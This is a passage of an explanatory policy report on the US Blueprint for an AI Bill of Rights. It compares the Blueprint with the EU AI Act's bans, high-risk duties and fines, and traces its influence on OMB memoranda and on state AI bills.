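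Resistance inside the government may also have helped keep the Blueprint non-binding. OSTP consulted more than two dozen departments, including some that would have had to change their practices under a binding text. In *AI Bill of Rights*, Janet Haven, director of the research institute Data & Society, said the length of the disclaimer suggested "a line-by-line negotiation" with parties who wanted fewer limits on the technology. She was inferring this from the text, but the inference is plausible because the disclaimer is most detailed on policing, defense and intelligence, where agencies had the most to lose.

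### The dispute over whether it mattered

On the day of publication, the Wired writer Khari Johnson called the Blueprint "toothless against Big Tech", as quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Bill of Rights* (2022). Johnson argued that the Blueprint was aimed mainly at the federal government, so it would change how algorithms were used only if it influenced what agencies bought and deployed, or helped people such as parents and workers to ask harder questions. Johnson added that it had no power over the companies that do most to shape the technology, and contrasted it with the stricter law that the EU was then drafting.

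Brookings similarly concluded in a commentary that legislation "might be the only way to make these rights stick". It argued that many companies profit from keeping their systems opaque, so asking them to explain those systems voluntarily may be too ambitious. It preferred separate rules for fields such as healthcare, housing and education to a copy of the AI Act.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, had the opposite worry. Its vice president for technology, Jordan Crenshaw, warned that some of the recommendations "could handcuff America's ability to compete on the global stage". He also objected that the definition of automated systems was too broad. The Chamber preferred voluntary, risk-based frameworks like the one the National Institute of Standards and Technology was then developing.

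Crenshaw's warning applied only if policymakers turned the recommendations into rules. He and Johnson therefore agreed that the Blueprint had no immediate effect on companies. The Chamber was trying to stop it from becoming a draft for legislation. This effort is some evidence that business took the document seriously, though lobby groups often object to proposals that are never adopted.

Haven offered the fullest defense, arguing that critics had missed a large change in official thinking, from letting the industry regulate itself to treating algorithmic harm as a civil rights issue. Earlier frameworks had relied on terms such as "trust" and "ethics", which each company could interpret for itself, while rights have a long legal tradition behind them. She also praised the Blueprint's attention to harms that affect whole communities, but criticized its gaps on law enforcement, defense and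 low-wage workers managed by algorithms.

She added that many articles of the original Bill of Rights were not enforceable when first drafted either. This is true, but those drafts were proposed amendments to the Constitution, which set out how they could become law. Congress sent them to the states in 1789, and by 1791 enough states had ratified ten of them for them to become law. The Blueprint was not part of any such procedure, so someone would have had to start one.

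Two scholars of digital ethics made the same comparison in early 2023 and drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that a bill of rights must by definition be enforceable, because it guarantees certain rights to certain people. They admired the Blueprint's concern for communities, which they considered unique among comparable national visions for AI, and thought the Blueprint might change how the federal government behaved. But they thought private companies would probably ignore it unless legislation followed. Some companies might adopt parts of it voluntarily or pick up practices from federal agencies, but they did not expect this to be common.

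They saw state legislation as another way to give the principles force, and cited an Illinois law on biometric data, such as face scans and fingerprints. That law lets people sue companies that collect such data without permission, a right the Blueprint did not create. Facebook agreed to pay hundreds of millions of dollars to settle one such case over its use of facial recognition.

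## How does the EU AI Act turn similar aims into legal duties?

The AI Act regulates an AI system much like a toy or a medical device. The company that makes it must meet set requirements before selling it, and public authorities can inspect it, demand changes or take it off the market. The Blueprint was addressed to the people whom automated systems affect, while the Act is addressed mostly to companies and public bodies, which owe most of their duties to regulators rather than to those people.

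The EU AI Act's duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. If a hospital buys a high-risk system, the vendor must test it before sale and the hospital must monitor how it performs in use. The Blueprint did not specify how to divide this work.

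The Act also covers fewer kinds of software than the Blueprint. *Article 3* defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A simple scoring formula that officials wrote by hand would normally fall outside this definition, though the Blueprint covered it.

Most AI systems that meet the Act's definition, such as spam filters, face almost no specific duties. The Act concentrates on banned practices, high-risk systems, systems that people could mistake for a human or whose output they could mistake for real, and the large models that many other products run on.

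### Prohibited practices

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that do any of the following. The wording is simplified from the text the Council of the EU approved in 2024.

- Manipulate people through subliminal or deceptive techniques, in ways likely to cause significant harm.
- Exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to the same effect.
- Score people on their behavior or personality, if the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to penalties in an unrelated part of life.
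- Predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits.
- Build facial recognition databases by scraping images from the internet or security cameras indiscriminately.
- Infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
- Use biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, religion, union membership or sexual orientation.
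- Identify people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement.

The last ban has large exceptions. Police may use live facial recognition to search for missing people and certain victims, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in serious crimes. Their country must first have a law that allows it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start immediately but must ask for approval within 24 hours.

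The other bans are narrow too. The ban on predicting crime, for example, covers only assessments of individuals. The patrol software described in the Blueprint assesses places, so this ban would not stop a European police force from using it.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A provider violates the bans by selling a system meant to generate such material, or one that foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer violates them only by using a system to generate it.

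### Which systems are high-risk

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of its purpose or because of the product it belongs to. The product rule applies when EU law requires a third party to assess a product, such as a medical device or a lift, and the AI system is either a safety component of that product or the product itself.

The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The list covers far fewer systems than the Blueprint, which includes those that could "meaningfully impact" someone. For instance, Annex III does not name tenant screening, although a tool that rates tenants' creditworthiness would probably qualify. The Commission can add uses within the eight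 areas, but adding an area would need new legislation.

A provider can also conclude that a system whose use is on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption. A provider that relies on it must record its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement, but according to the law firm Freshfields, legislators kept it in a lighter form.

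The boundary is still unclear in practice. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with examples by February 2026. They were still drafts when the Omnibus came out that July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

### What providers of high-risk systems must do

The provider must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are under normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must then feed data from the system's actual use back into the process. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", and the provider makes that judgment initially.

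The provider must test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds it has defined in advance. The Act does not set those thresholds. In this respect it is hardly more precise than the Blueprint, but a European regulator can ask a provider to justify its choice.

The Act also requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people on whom deployers will use the system, and as free of errors as possible. The provider must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures against them, paying particular attention to feedback loops like the one in the Blueprint's policing example.

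Testing for bias often requires sensitive data, such as ethnicity, which EU law generally restricts. The Act therefore allows providers to process such data for this purpose under strict conditions, including that they delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, without requiring bias testing in either case.

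Documentation is the part of the Act that most resembles ordinary product regulation. The provider must:

- prepare a technical file before sale and keep it up to date;
- build the system so that it records events automatically;
- give deployers instructions that state its accuracy, its known limits and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups.

Regulators can demand the technical file, but the public cannot, whereas the Blueprint favored publication.

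Human oversight is a shared duty under the Act. The provider must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The people overseeing the system must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets all these requirements. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider does this itself. Only biometric systems on that list may need an independent assessor, known as a notified body. AI in regulated products goes through the product's existing procedure, which often involves an outside assessor. Once the system passes, the provider signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark familiar from electrical goods and, for most Annex III uses, registers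 the system.

Self-assessment makes technical standards very important. A provider that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one of the standards, on quality management, by October 2026. Without standards, providers have to work out for themselves what "sufficiently representative" means for their product.

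The Act also imposes compliance costs, which the Blueprint did not. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. That amount is small for a large software vendor but could matter to a start-up with one product.

### What deployers must do

A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data suits the system's purpose. It must also report serious problems to the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers that use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must also tell those people.

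Some deployers must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use an AI system. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, then report the results to the regulator. This is the nearest EU counterpart to the Blueprint's algorithmic impact assessment. It applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance, so an ordinary private employer does not have to do one.

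The clearest right the Act gives individuals is the right to an explanation, in Article 86. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. Under the wording given in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, the deployer must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

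The level of detail an explanation requires is open to argument. BEUC, the European consumer organization that campaigned for the right, insists in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. A deployer might prefer to say only that software assessed the application and that experience counted most. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble also describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, but the article itself omits that word. The two passages could therefore lead to different results when a human has weighed several factors.

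### Transparency and general-purpose models

Some duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect its origin. Deployers must label deepfakes and tell people when using emotion recognition on them. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

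The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Parliament and the Council added it to the Commission's proposal. Providers must document each model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

The Act classes the most capable models as carrying "systemic risk", and the 2024 text presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or tampering. The Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice as a way to comply. However, European Parliament Research notes that only a formal standard would create a presumption of conformity, and that the Commission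 had not yet requested one.

The Blueprint has no equivalent chapter. OSTP published the Blueprint eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, and its principles deal more with how a system is used on people than with the underlying model.

### Regulators and fines

The national market surveillance authorities that enforce rules for other products also enforce most of the Act. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The Omnibus also gave it sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can inspect offices, demand access to systems and accept binding commitments from a company. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.

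Fines have three tiers, and the higher of the two figures sets the maximum.

| Infringement | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most duties of providers and deployers, and transparency rules | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit for a prohibited practice is therefore €140 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover, so one with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €700,000. The Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger companies, except for prohibited practices. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

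The middle tier of penalties does not cover the fundamental rights impact assessment or the right to an explanation, so the penalty for ignoring them depends largely on national law. However, the AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for breaking any applicable provision, including these two.

Anyone who suspects an infringement can complain to the market surveillance authority. The Act does not give the complainant a right to compensation, which has to come from other laws.

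### How the Act reaches companies outside the EU

Article 2 applies the Act to any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and to any deployer located in the EU. A further clause covers providers and deployers in other countries if someone uses their system's output in the EU. Without this clause, a bank in Frankfurt could send loan applications to a contractor in New York and receive the scores by email, and the contractor would have no duties under the Act.

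*The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) explains that the GDPR reaches organizations established outside the EU only if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior. The AI Act's output clause requires neither. The paper also notes that a recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while Article 2 requires only that the output be used there. If an American firm's client forwarded a report to a Paris office without telling the firm, the wording of Article 2 alone would cover the firm, but a court might also require intent, as the recital does.

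The Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint an authorized representative in the EU, because a fine would be difficult to enforce against a company with no European office or assets. Regulators can contact the representative and hold it to certain duties. Freshfields describes the representative as a separate role under the Act.

Article 2 also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and those developed solely for scientific research. Its exemption for security work is broader than the Blueprint's. The Act still covers ordinary policing, with exceptions.

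### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to begin. Guides written before then give outdated dates. The current timetable follows.

- 2 February 2025: the original bans, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI, which the Omnibus has since softened.
- 2 August 2025: rules for general-purpose models.
- 2 August 2026: most remaining provisions, including the transparency duties and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models.
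- 2 December 2026: the two new bans, and the end of a grace period for marking AI-generated content from systems already on the market.
- 2 December 2027: duties for high-risk systems on the Annex III list.
- 2 August 2028: duties for high-risk AI in regulated products.

As of December 2026, the bans, the transparency rules and the rules for general-purpose models therefore apply, but the duties most similar to the Blueprint's principles do not, because they are mostly for high-risk systems.

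EU legislators blamed the delay on missing standards and on member states slow to set up their authorities. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", arguing that the EU delayed the requirements without fixing a law that demands too much of high-risk systems. The National Law Review, by contrast, warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause. Both descriptions fit the text, which leaves the core requirements for Annex III systems nearly intact but postpones them by 16 months.

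An exemption for existing systems may matter more than the delay. If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the EU market before the relevant deadline, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. The provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but private companies have no such deadline. Frequent updates may end the exemption for much commercial software, depending on which updates regulators consider significant.

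### The five principles beside EU law

The AI Act is only one of the European laws that pursue the Blueprint's aims. Data protection and equality laws already covered several of those aims, and they bind companies now.

| Blueprint principle | Nearest duty in the AI Act | Other EU law | Where the Blueprint asks for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Providers of high-risk systems manage risks, test before sale and monitor afterwards | Product safety law | Consulting affected communities; access for independent researchers and journalists |
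| Algorithmic discrimination protections | Providers check data for bias; some deployers assess effects on fundamental rights | Equality law bans the discrimination itself | Comparing results across groups for every covered system; harm to whole communities |
| Data privacy | Bans on scraping faces and on inferring emotions at work or in education | The GDPR does most of the work | No continuous monitoring in workplaces or schools; no sale of sensitive data through brokers |
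| Notice and explanation | Notices about chatbots, deepfakes and high-risk decisions; explanations for most Annex III uses | The GDPR gives access to personal data and information about automated decisions | An explanation without having to ask, and for many more systems |
| Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback | Human oversight of high-risk systems | The GDPR gives a right to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions | Opting out in favor of a person, where appropriate |

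The AI Act partly addresses harm to communities. Several bans mention groups of people, and the Commission must consider disproportionate effects on a group when it adds a use to Annex III. But the right to an explanation belongs to an individual, and providers don't have to consult a neighborhood's residents before selling a system that will affect them. The Act mentions civil society's participation in design mainly as something that voluntary codes of conduct should encourage.

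The AI Act and the Blueprint differ more on opting out, because the Act gives people no right to have a human handle their case from the start. Instead, the Commission considers how hard it is to opt out as one factor in deciding whether a use is high-risk and should be regulated more strictly. The Act's human oversight also serves a different purpose from the Blueprint's human alternative. It puts a person in charge of the system, but an applicant may never speak to that person.

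The GDPR comes closer, because its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include explicit consent, but even then the person can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. Because the right covers only "solely" automated decisions, an organization can try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve the computer's choice. The AI Act's right to an explanation also covers decisions in which a human took part.

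### One hiring tool in Chicago and Munich

Suppose an American company sells software that scores and ranks job applications. A private retailer uses it to fill jobs in Chicago and Munich. In both cities, recruiters read only the 20 highest-ranked applications. An applicant in each city ranks 140th and receives a standard rejection.

Under the Blueprint, the Chicago applicant should have known about the software before it ranked her, received an explanation, and been able to reach a person who could reconsider the result. The vendor and the retailer should have tested the rankings for disparities. But the Blueprint gave her no legal right to demand any of this from either company, even in October 2022.

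Her enforceable rights come from other laws. Federal civil rights law prohibits discrimination in hiring, whether a manager or a computer ranks the applicants. Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has specifically barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in recruitment. It also requires employers to give notice when they use AI in recruitment, but that clause refers to employees, so whether it covers applicants depends on how the state applies it. If she suspects discrimination, she can file a charge against the retailer with the state's human rights department or the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Neither law gives her a general right to learn why she ranked 140th, so she may find out only if an investigation or lawsuit forces the companies to disclose it.

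In Munich, the AI Act applies to both companies because the vendor has placed its product on the EU market and the retailer uses it there. The Act also covers output used in the EU, so it would still apply if the retailer's head office in Chicago ran the software and sent the ranking to Germany. Software for selecting applicants is on the Annex III list, and the vendor cannot claim the exemption for minor tasks because this tool profiles people.

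In December 2026, however, the Munich applicant would rely mainly on the GDPR. She can ask the retailer for the personal data it holds on her, including her score, and it must normally reply within a month. She can also argue that the decision was fully automated, because no recruiter read her application. The EU's Court of Justice strengthened such arguments in 2023 by ruling that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. If she is right, she can ask the retailer for a meaningful explanation of the logic behind the decision, have a person review her application, and contest the outcome.

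If she suspects discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, age or disability, she can claim compensation from the retailer under German equality law, but she must do so within a short deadline. The AI Act would already help her if the tool had inferred her emotions from a video interview, which the Act prohibits. She could then complain to the German market surveillance authority, and both companies would risk a fine in the highest tier.

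It is unclear whether she can already use the Act's right to an explanation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the right's starting date as 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not postpone that article by name. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the retailer could reasonably refuse to give her an explanation until then.

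From 2 December 2027, the retailer would have to tell applicants that it uses the system and, on request, explain the system's part in a rejection. These duties would apply even if a recruiter had looked at every application. DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, quotes a clause under which the new right to an explanation applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR might still govern a fully automated rejection. The vendor would have to manage the system's risks, check its data for bias, document it and assess its conformity. It would owe those duties to regulators. The applicant could not demand the test results from the vendor, but she could ask the authority to investigate.

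All of this assumes that the tool is new or has changed significantly. If the vendor had put it on the EU market in 2026 and not changed its design, the exemption for existing systems would cover both companies, and the applicant would again have to rely on the GDPR and German equality law. That position could change too, because the EU is negotiating a separate package on data and cybersecurity law. Freshfields expects an agreement in the first half of 2027, before the duties for hiring software begin.

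## Did the Blueprint change policy inside the United States?

The Blueprint's clearest effect in the United States was on the federal government's own use of AI. Before March 2024, federal departments had done little in the Blueprint's name. That month the president's budget office, OMB, turned much of it into rules that agencies had to follow, and some of the Blueprint's wording survives in the Trump administration's replacement. Several state legislatures also borrowed from it, but most of the resulting bills failed, and Colorado narrowed the most ambitious one before it took effect.

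### The first year in the federal departments

Weeks after the launch, Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution reviewed what agencies were doing about the harms OSTP had described. In *The AI Bill of Rights makes uneven progress on algorithmic protections*, he argued against dismissing the Blueprint as toothless and said it should be judged by what agencies did with their own legal powers.

He thought federal agencies were doing a good deal. The Federal Trade Commission had proposed rules on commercial surveillance. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had issued guidance on hiring software and disability. The Department of Housing and Urban Development was leading a plan to fix unfair property valuations, including those from automated models that make larger errors in mostly Black neighborhoods.

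Engler also found large gaps. No agency had announced work on the algorithms that set the price of college for many students. The Labor Department's only project on workplace surveillance concerned workers who were trying to organize unions. He was most troubled by federal law enforcement, which had announced no new standards for its extensive use of AI and sent no speaker to the launch.

Much of the progress Engler lists began before the Blueprint came out. The housing department's plan, for example, dates from March 2022, and the hiring guidance from May. His review therefore shows that the agencies and OSTP were pursuing similar policies, but not that OSTP caused the agencies to act.

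Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024), in *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, looked for evidence of a causal link. About a year after the launch, they began searching the public records of the 15 federal departments. Only five had mentioned the Blueprint by name in any public document: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve departments, including those five, had done work since October 2022 that matched at least one of the principles. (The study names only Interior and Transportation as exceptions, which leaves one department unaccounted for.)

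The researchers struggled to connect any of this work to the Blueprint, because most of it began earlier or had another explanation. The Department of Health and Human Services had published an AI strategy in January 2021 and a guide to trustworthy AI that September. An advisory board had proposed ethical principles for the Defense Department's AI in 2019. The Treasury appointed an official for responsible AI in December 2022 under Trump's Executive Order 13960. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had also given every department a new reason to pay attention to AI.

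Lage and colleagues concluded that the Blueprint's impact across the departments had been "limited to non-existent", but they acknowledged that their method could miss some influence. An official who takes advice from a White House office has no reason to record it. Finding such influence would require interviews, a closer look at units within departments, and research on independent agencies. The omission of independent agencies matters because three of the most active bodies on Engler's list, including the Federal Trade Commission, lie outside the 15 departments.

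Engler's review also suggests why departments might have ignored a white paper. They had often done the minimum even when they had formal instructions. Executive Order 13960 required civilian agencies to publish inventories of their AI systems, and the official guidance called for only the department, the system's name and a description. Almost every department provided nothing more. In a separate directive of December 2020, OMB asked agencies how their existing powers might apply to AI. Only Health and Human Services gave a meaningful answer, and seven other departments, including Labor, Justice and Education, did not respond.

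### From white paper to binding memorandum

The White House did more than the departments to give the Blueprint legal effect. In February 2023, four months after the Blueprint's launch, President Biden signed Executive Order 14091 on racial equity, which directed agencies to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination. Its definition of that term repeated OSTP's phrase "unjustified different treatment or impacts disfavoring people", a match too close to be a coincidence.

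Biden's main order on AI followed in October 2023. In the official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the Blueprint appears twice. One passage merely lists it among earlier steps that the administration would build on. In the other, Biden instructed OMB to set required minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, these were to include six practices "derived from" the Blueprint and from the voluntary risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST):

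- consulting the public;
- assessing the quality of data;
- assessing and reducing disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination;
- giving notice that AI is in use;
- monitoring systems after deployment;
- offering human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions.

On 28 March 2024, OMB issued the rules in a memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, known by its number, M-24-10. Agencies had until 1 December to adopt the minimum practices or stop using any AI that did not comply. An agency had to test each covered system under realistic conditions and have someone who had not helped develop it review the results. If the system affected people's rights, the agency also had to compare its performance across demographic groups and check whether the system could use other data as a proxy for a characteristic such as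 race. If the agency could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the system for decisions.

Friedler and Selbst (2025) make the strongest case that much of this came from the Blueprint in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*. Sorelle Friedler is not neutral, since she helped write the Blueprint at OSTP and contributed to the memorandum. But their main evidence is the wording of the two documents, which anyone can compare.

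OMB sorted systems that affect people's rights into those affecting civil rights, equal opportunities, and access to critical services. OSTP had used the same three groups in the Blueprint, in the same order and with many of the same examples. The two documents' passages on testing share several phrases, and both call for test conditions that "mirror as closely as possible the conditions in which" the system will operate. Both documents also provide for timely human consideration through a "fallback and escalation system", a phrase unusual enough to make independent drafting very unlikely.

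OMB borrowed from the Blueprint without drawing attention to it. In its section on minimum practices, it named the Blueprint as one of several sources that agencies were encouraged to consult for additional ideas. A search for the title would therefore miss most of what OMB took from it. The same problem could affect the count by Lage and colleagues, because they relied partly on mentions by name.

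The Blueprint was not why OMB wrote a memorandum. Congress had called for guidance on agencies' use of AI in a 2020 law and again in 2022, and OMB published a 26-page draft two days after Biden signed his order, so its staff must have started well before then. Without the Blueprint, agencies would probably still have received some binding rules, but different ones. Friedler and Selbst point out that OMB could have relied more on the NIST framework, which lets each organization decide which risks matter and how much risk to accept. OMB instead followed OSTP in naming the harms that agencies had to prevent.

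The OMB memorandum did not carry over all of the Blueprint. Data privacy, the Blueprint's third principle, was not a focus. Friedler and Selbst report that some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 already did everything necessary, and a different part of OMB handled privacy. The memorandum's scope was also narrower. OSTP had included any system that could "meaningfully impact" people, whereas OMB looked at whether a system's output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action.

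OMB also allowed many exceptions. The minimum practices did not apply to intelligence agencies. Other agencies could request an extension of up to a year, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical work. People could opt out in favor of a human only "where practicable", and agencies did not have to offer an opt-out for AI used solely to detect fraud or investigate crimes.

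Agencies differed greatly in how seriously they took the rules. Veterans Affairs reported 229 uses of AI, of which 145 affected safety or rights. It obtained extensions for almost all of those 145, but its assessments of the rest were detailed. For a model that predicts veterans' suicide risk, it discussed the risks that doctors would rely too much on the score and that bias would skew who received care. The Justice Department reported 240 uses, 140 of them affecting safety or rights, and obtained no extensions. It listed the key risks as "None" for every system already in use that it had to assess, including ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system with well-known accuracy problems.

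The memorandum affected private companies only when they sold AI to the government, since an agency might need a vendor's test results or documentation to comply. A private employer or landlord could still ignore the Blueprint.

### What the Trump administration kept

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and the earlier order that had adopted OSTP's definition of algorithmic discrimination. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the government's policy and gave OMB 60 days to revise its memorandum, M-24-10, which remained in force in the meantime. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) explains that revoking Biden's order did not undo the actions agencies had taken under it.

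OMB replaced the memorandum on 3 April 2025. Agencies had been required to apply the practices derived from the Blueprint for only about four months, since the December deadline, and Biden was president for the first seven weeks of that period.

The replacement, OMB's M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), has a very different tone. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and adopt AI faster. However, OMB kept the basic rule that an agency must follow a set of minimum practices or stop using the system. It merged the categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into one, "high-impact" AI. The largest changes were in the areas where the Blueprint had focused most on individuals and discrimination.

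| Blueprint principle | Biden memorandum, M-24-10 | Trump memorandum, M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Impact assessment, realistic testing, independent review, monitoring | Kept in shorter form |
| Algorithmic discrimination protections | Compare results across groups, look for proxies, reduce harmful disparities | Separate requirements removed; agencies monitor for possible violations of civil rights law |
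| Data privacy | Not a focus | Impact assessments cover possible effects on privacy |
| Notice and explanation | Public inventory; notice to people who use the service or receive an adverse decision | Public inventory kept; individual notice removed |
| Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback | Opt-out where practicable; human review and remedy | Opt-out removed, except in some pilot projects; human review and appeal kept "when appropriate" |

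Under the Biden memorandum, a federal agency that refused someone a benefit normally had to tell the applicant if AI had contributed to the refusal. The Trump memorandum still calls for a human review and a chance to appeal, but it no longer requires that notice. As a result, an applicant may not know what to challenge, as happened to the Medicaid client in the Blueprint.

The memorandum no longer contains the words "equity" and "bias". Friedler and Selbst admit that some cuts are hard to interpret, since OMB shortened the text by about a third and merging the categories made some passages redundant. But they think OMB meant to weaken the protection against discrimination. Agencies previously had to reduce harmful disparities even if not clearly illegal, whereas the new text refers only to possible violations of existing law. The administration also reads that law narrowly. In another order,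 Trump declared that holding people liable for discriminatory effects, rather than intentional discrimination, violates the Constitution.

Even so, the administration that removed the Blueprint from the White House website kept some of OSTP's wording in a rule that binds agencies today. Part of the rule's definition of high-impact AI refers to "access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment, and other programs". The Blueprint had "equitable access to education, housing, credit, employment, and other programs". OMB added "insurance" in 2024 and dropped "equitable" in 2025, but kept the rest of the list in the same order.

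This does not mean that the Blueprint persuaded the new administration. The laws calling for OMB guidance were still in force, and so was Trump's own Executive Order 13960. Some of the same people were also involved, including Lynne Parker, a senior OSTP official in Trump's second term who had worked there under Biden and in Trump's first term. And revising an existing memorandum was easier than starting again.

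The new deadline for compliance was 3 April 2026. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, then asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements, including the Labor Department, NASA, Veterans Affairs and the Environmental Protection Agency. Others still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. Some agencies had reclassified systems, which may have corrected mistakes but could also be an easy way to avoid the minimum practices, since these apply only to high-impact AI.

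### State bills that borrowed from the Blueprint

State legislatures could write the principles into law for private companies, and some of them tried within months.

Connecticut provides the best-documented case of a legislature acting because of the Blueprint. Its Senate Bill 1103, which became law in June 2023, named the Blueprint and set up a working group to assess it. The group had to recommend whether Connecticut should adopt its own AI bill of rights based on the Blueprint, and whether to regulate private companies along the same lines. The law also required state agencies to list their AI systems and check them for discriminatory effects.

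The group's work led to a bill on high-risk AI rather than a bill of rights. Senate Bill 2 would have placed duties on companies that develop or use AI for important decisions about people. Connecticut's Senate passed it in 2024, but Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto and the House did not vote on it. The same happened to a revised version in 2025.

In August 2023, California's legislature adopted Senate Concurrent Resolution 17, which affirmed its commitment to the Blueprint's principles but had no legal force. Assembly Bill 331, introduced the same year, would have required impact assessments for automated decision tools. It defined algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified differential treatment or impacts disfavoring people" on protected grounds, which is OSTP's definition with one word slightly changed. The bill failed, as did a successor in 2024.

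New York legislators wrote the closest copy of the Blueprint. Assembly Bill 8129, introduced in October 2023, and its Senate counterpart, S8209, would have created a "New York artificial intelligence bill of rights". The bill covered all five of the Blueprint's principles and would have turned OSTP's recommendations into requirements, with a penalty of at least three times the damage a violation caused. Neither version left committee before the session ended in 2024.

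Oklahoma's House Bill 3453, from the same year, resembled the Blueprint less closely. Some of the rights it listed were similar to the Blueprint's, such as a right to know when one is dealing with AI and a right not to suffer discrimination from a biased model. Others addressed newer worries about generative AI, including a right to rely on watermarks and a right to approve media made from one's voice or image. The bill provided no remedy for people whose rights a company ignored, and it did not become law either.

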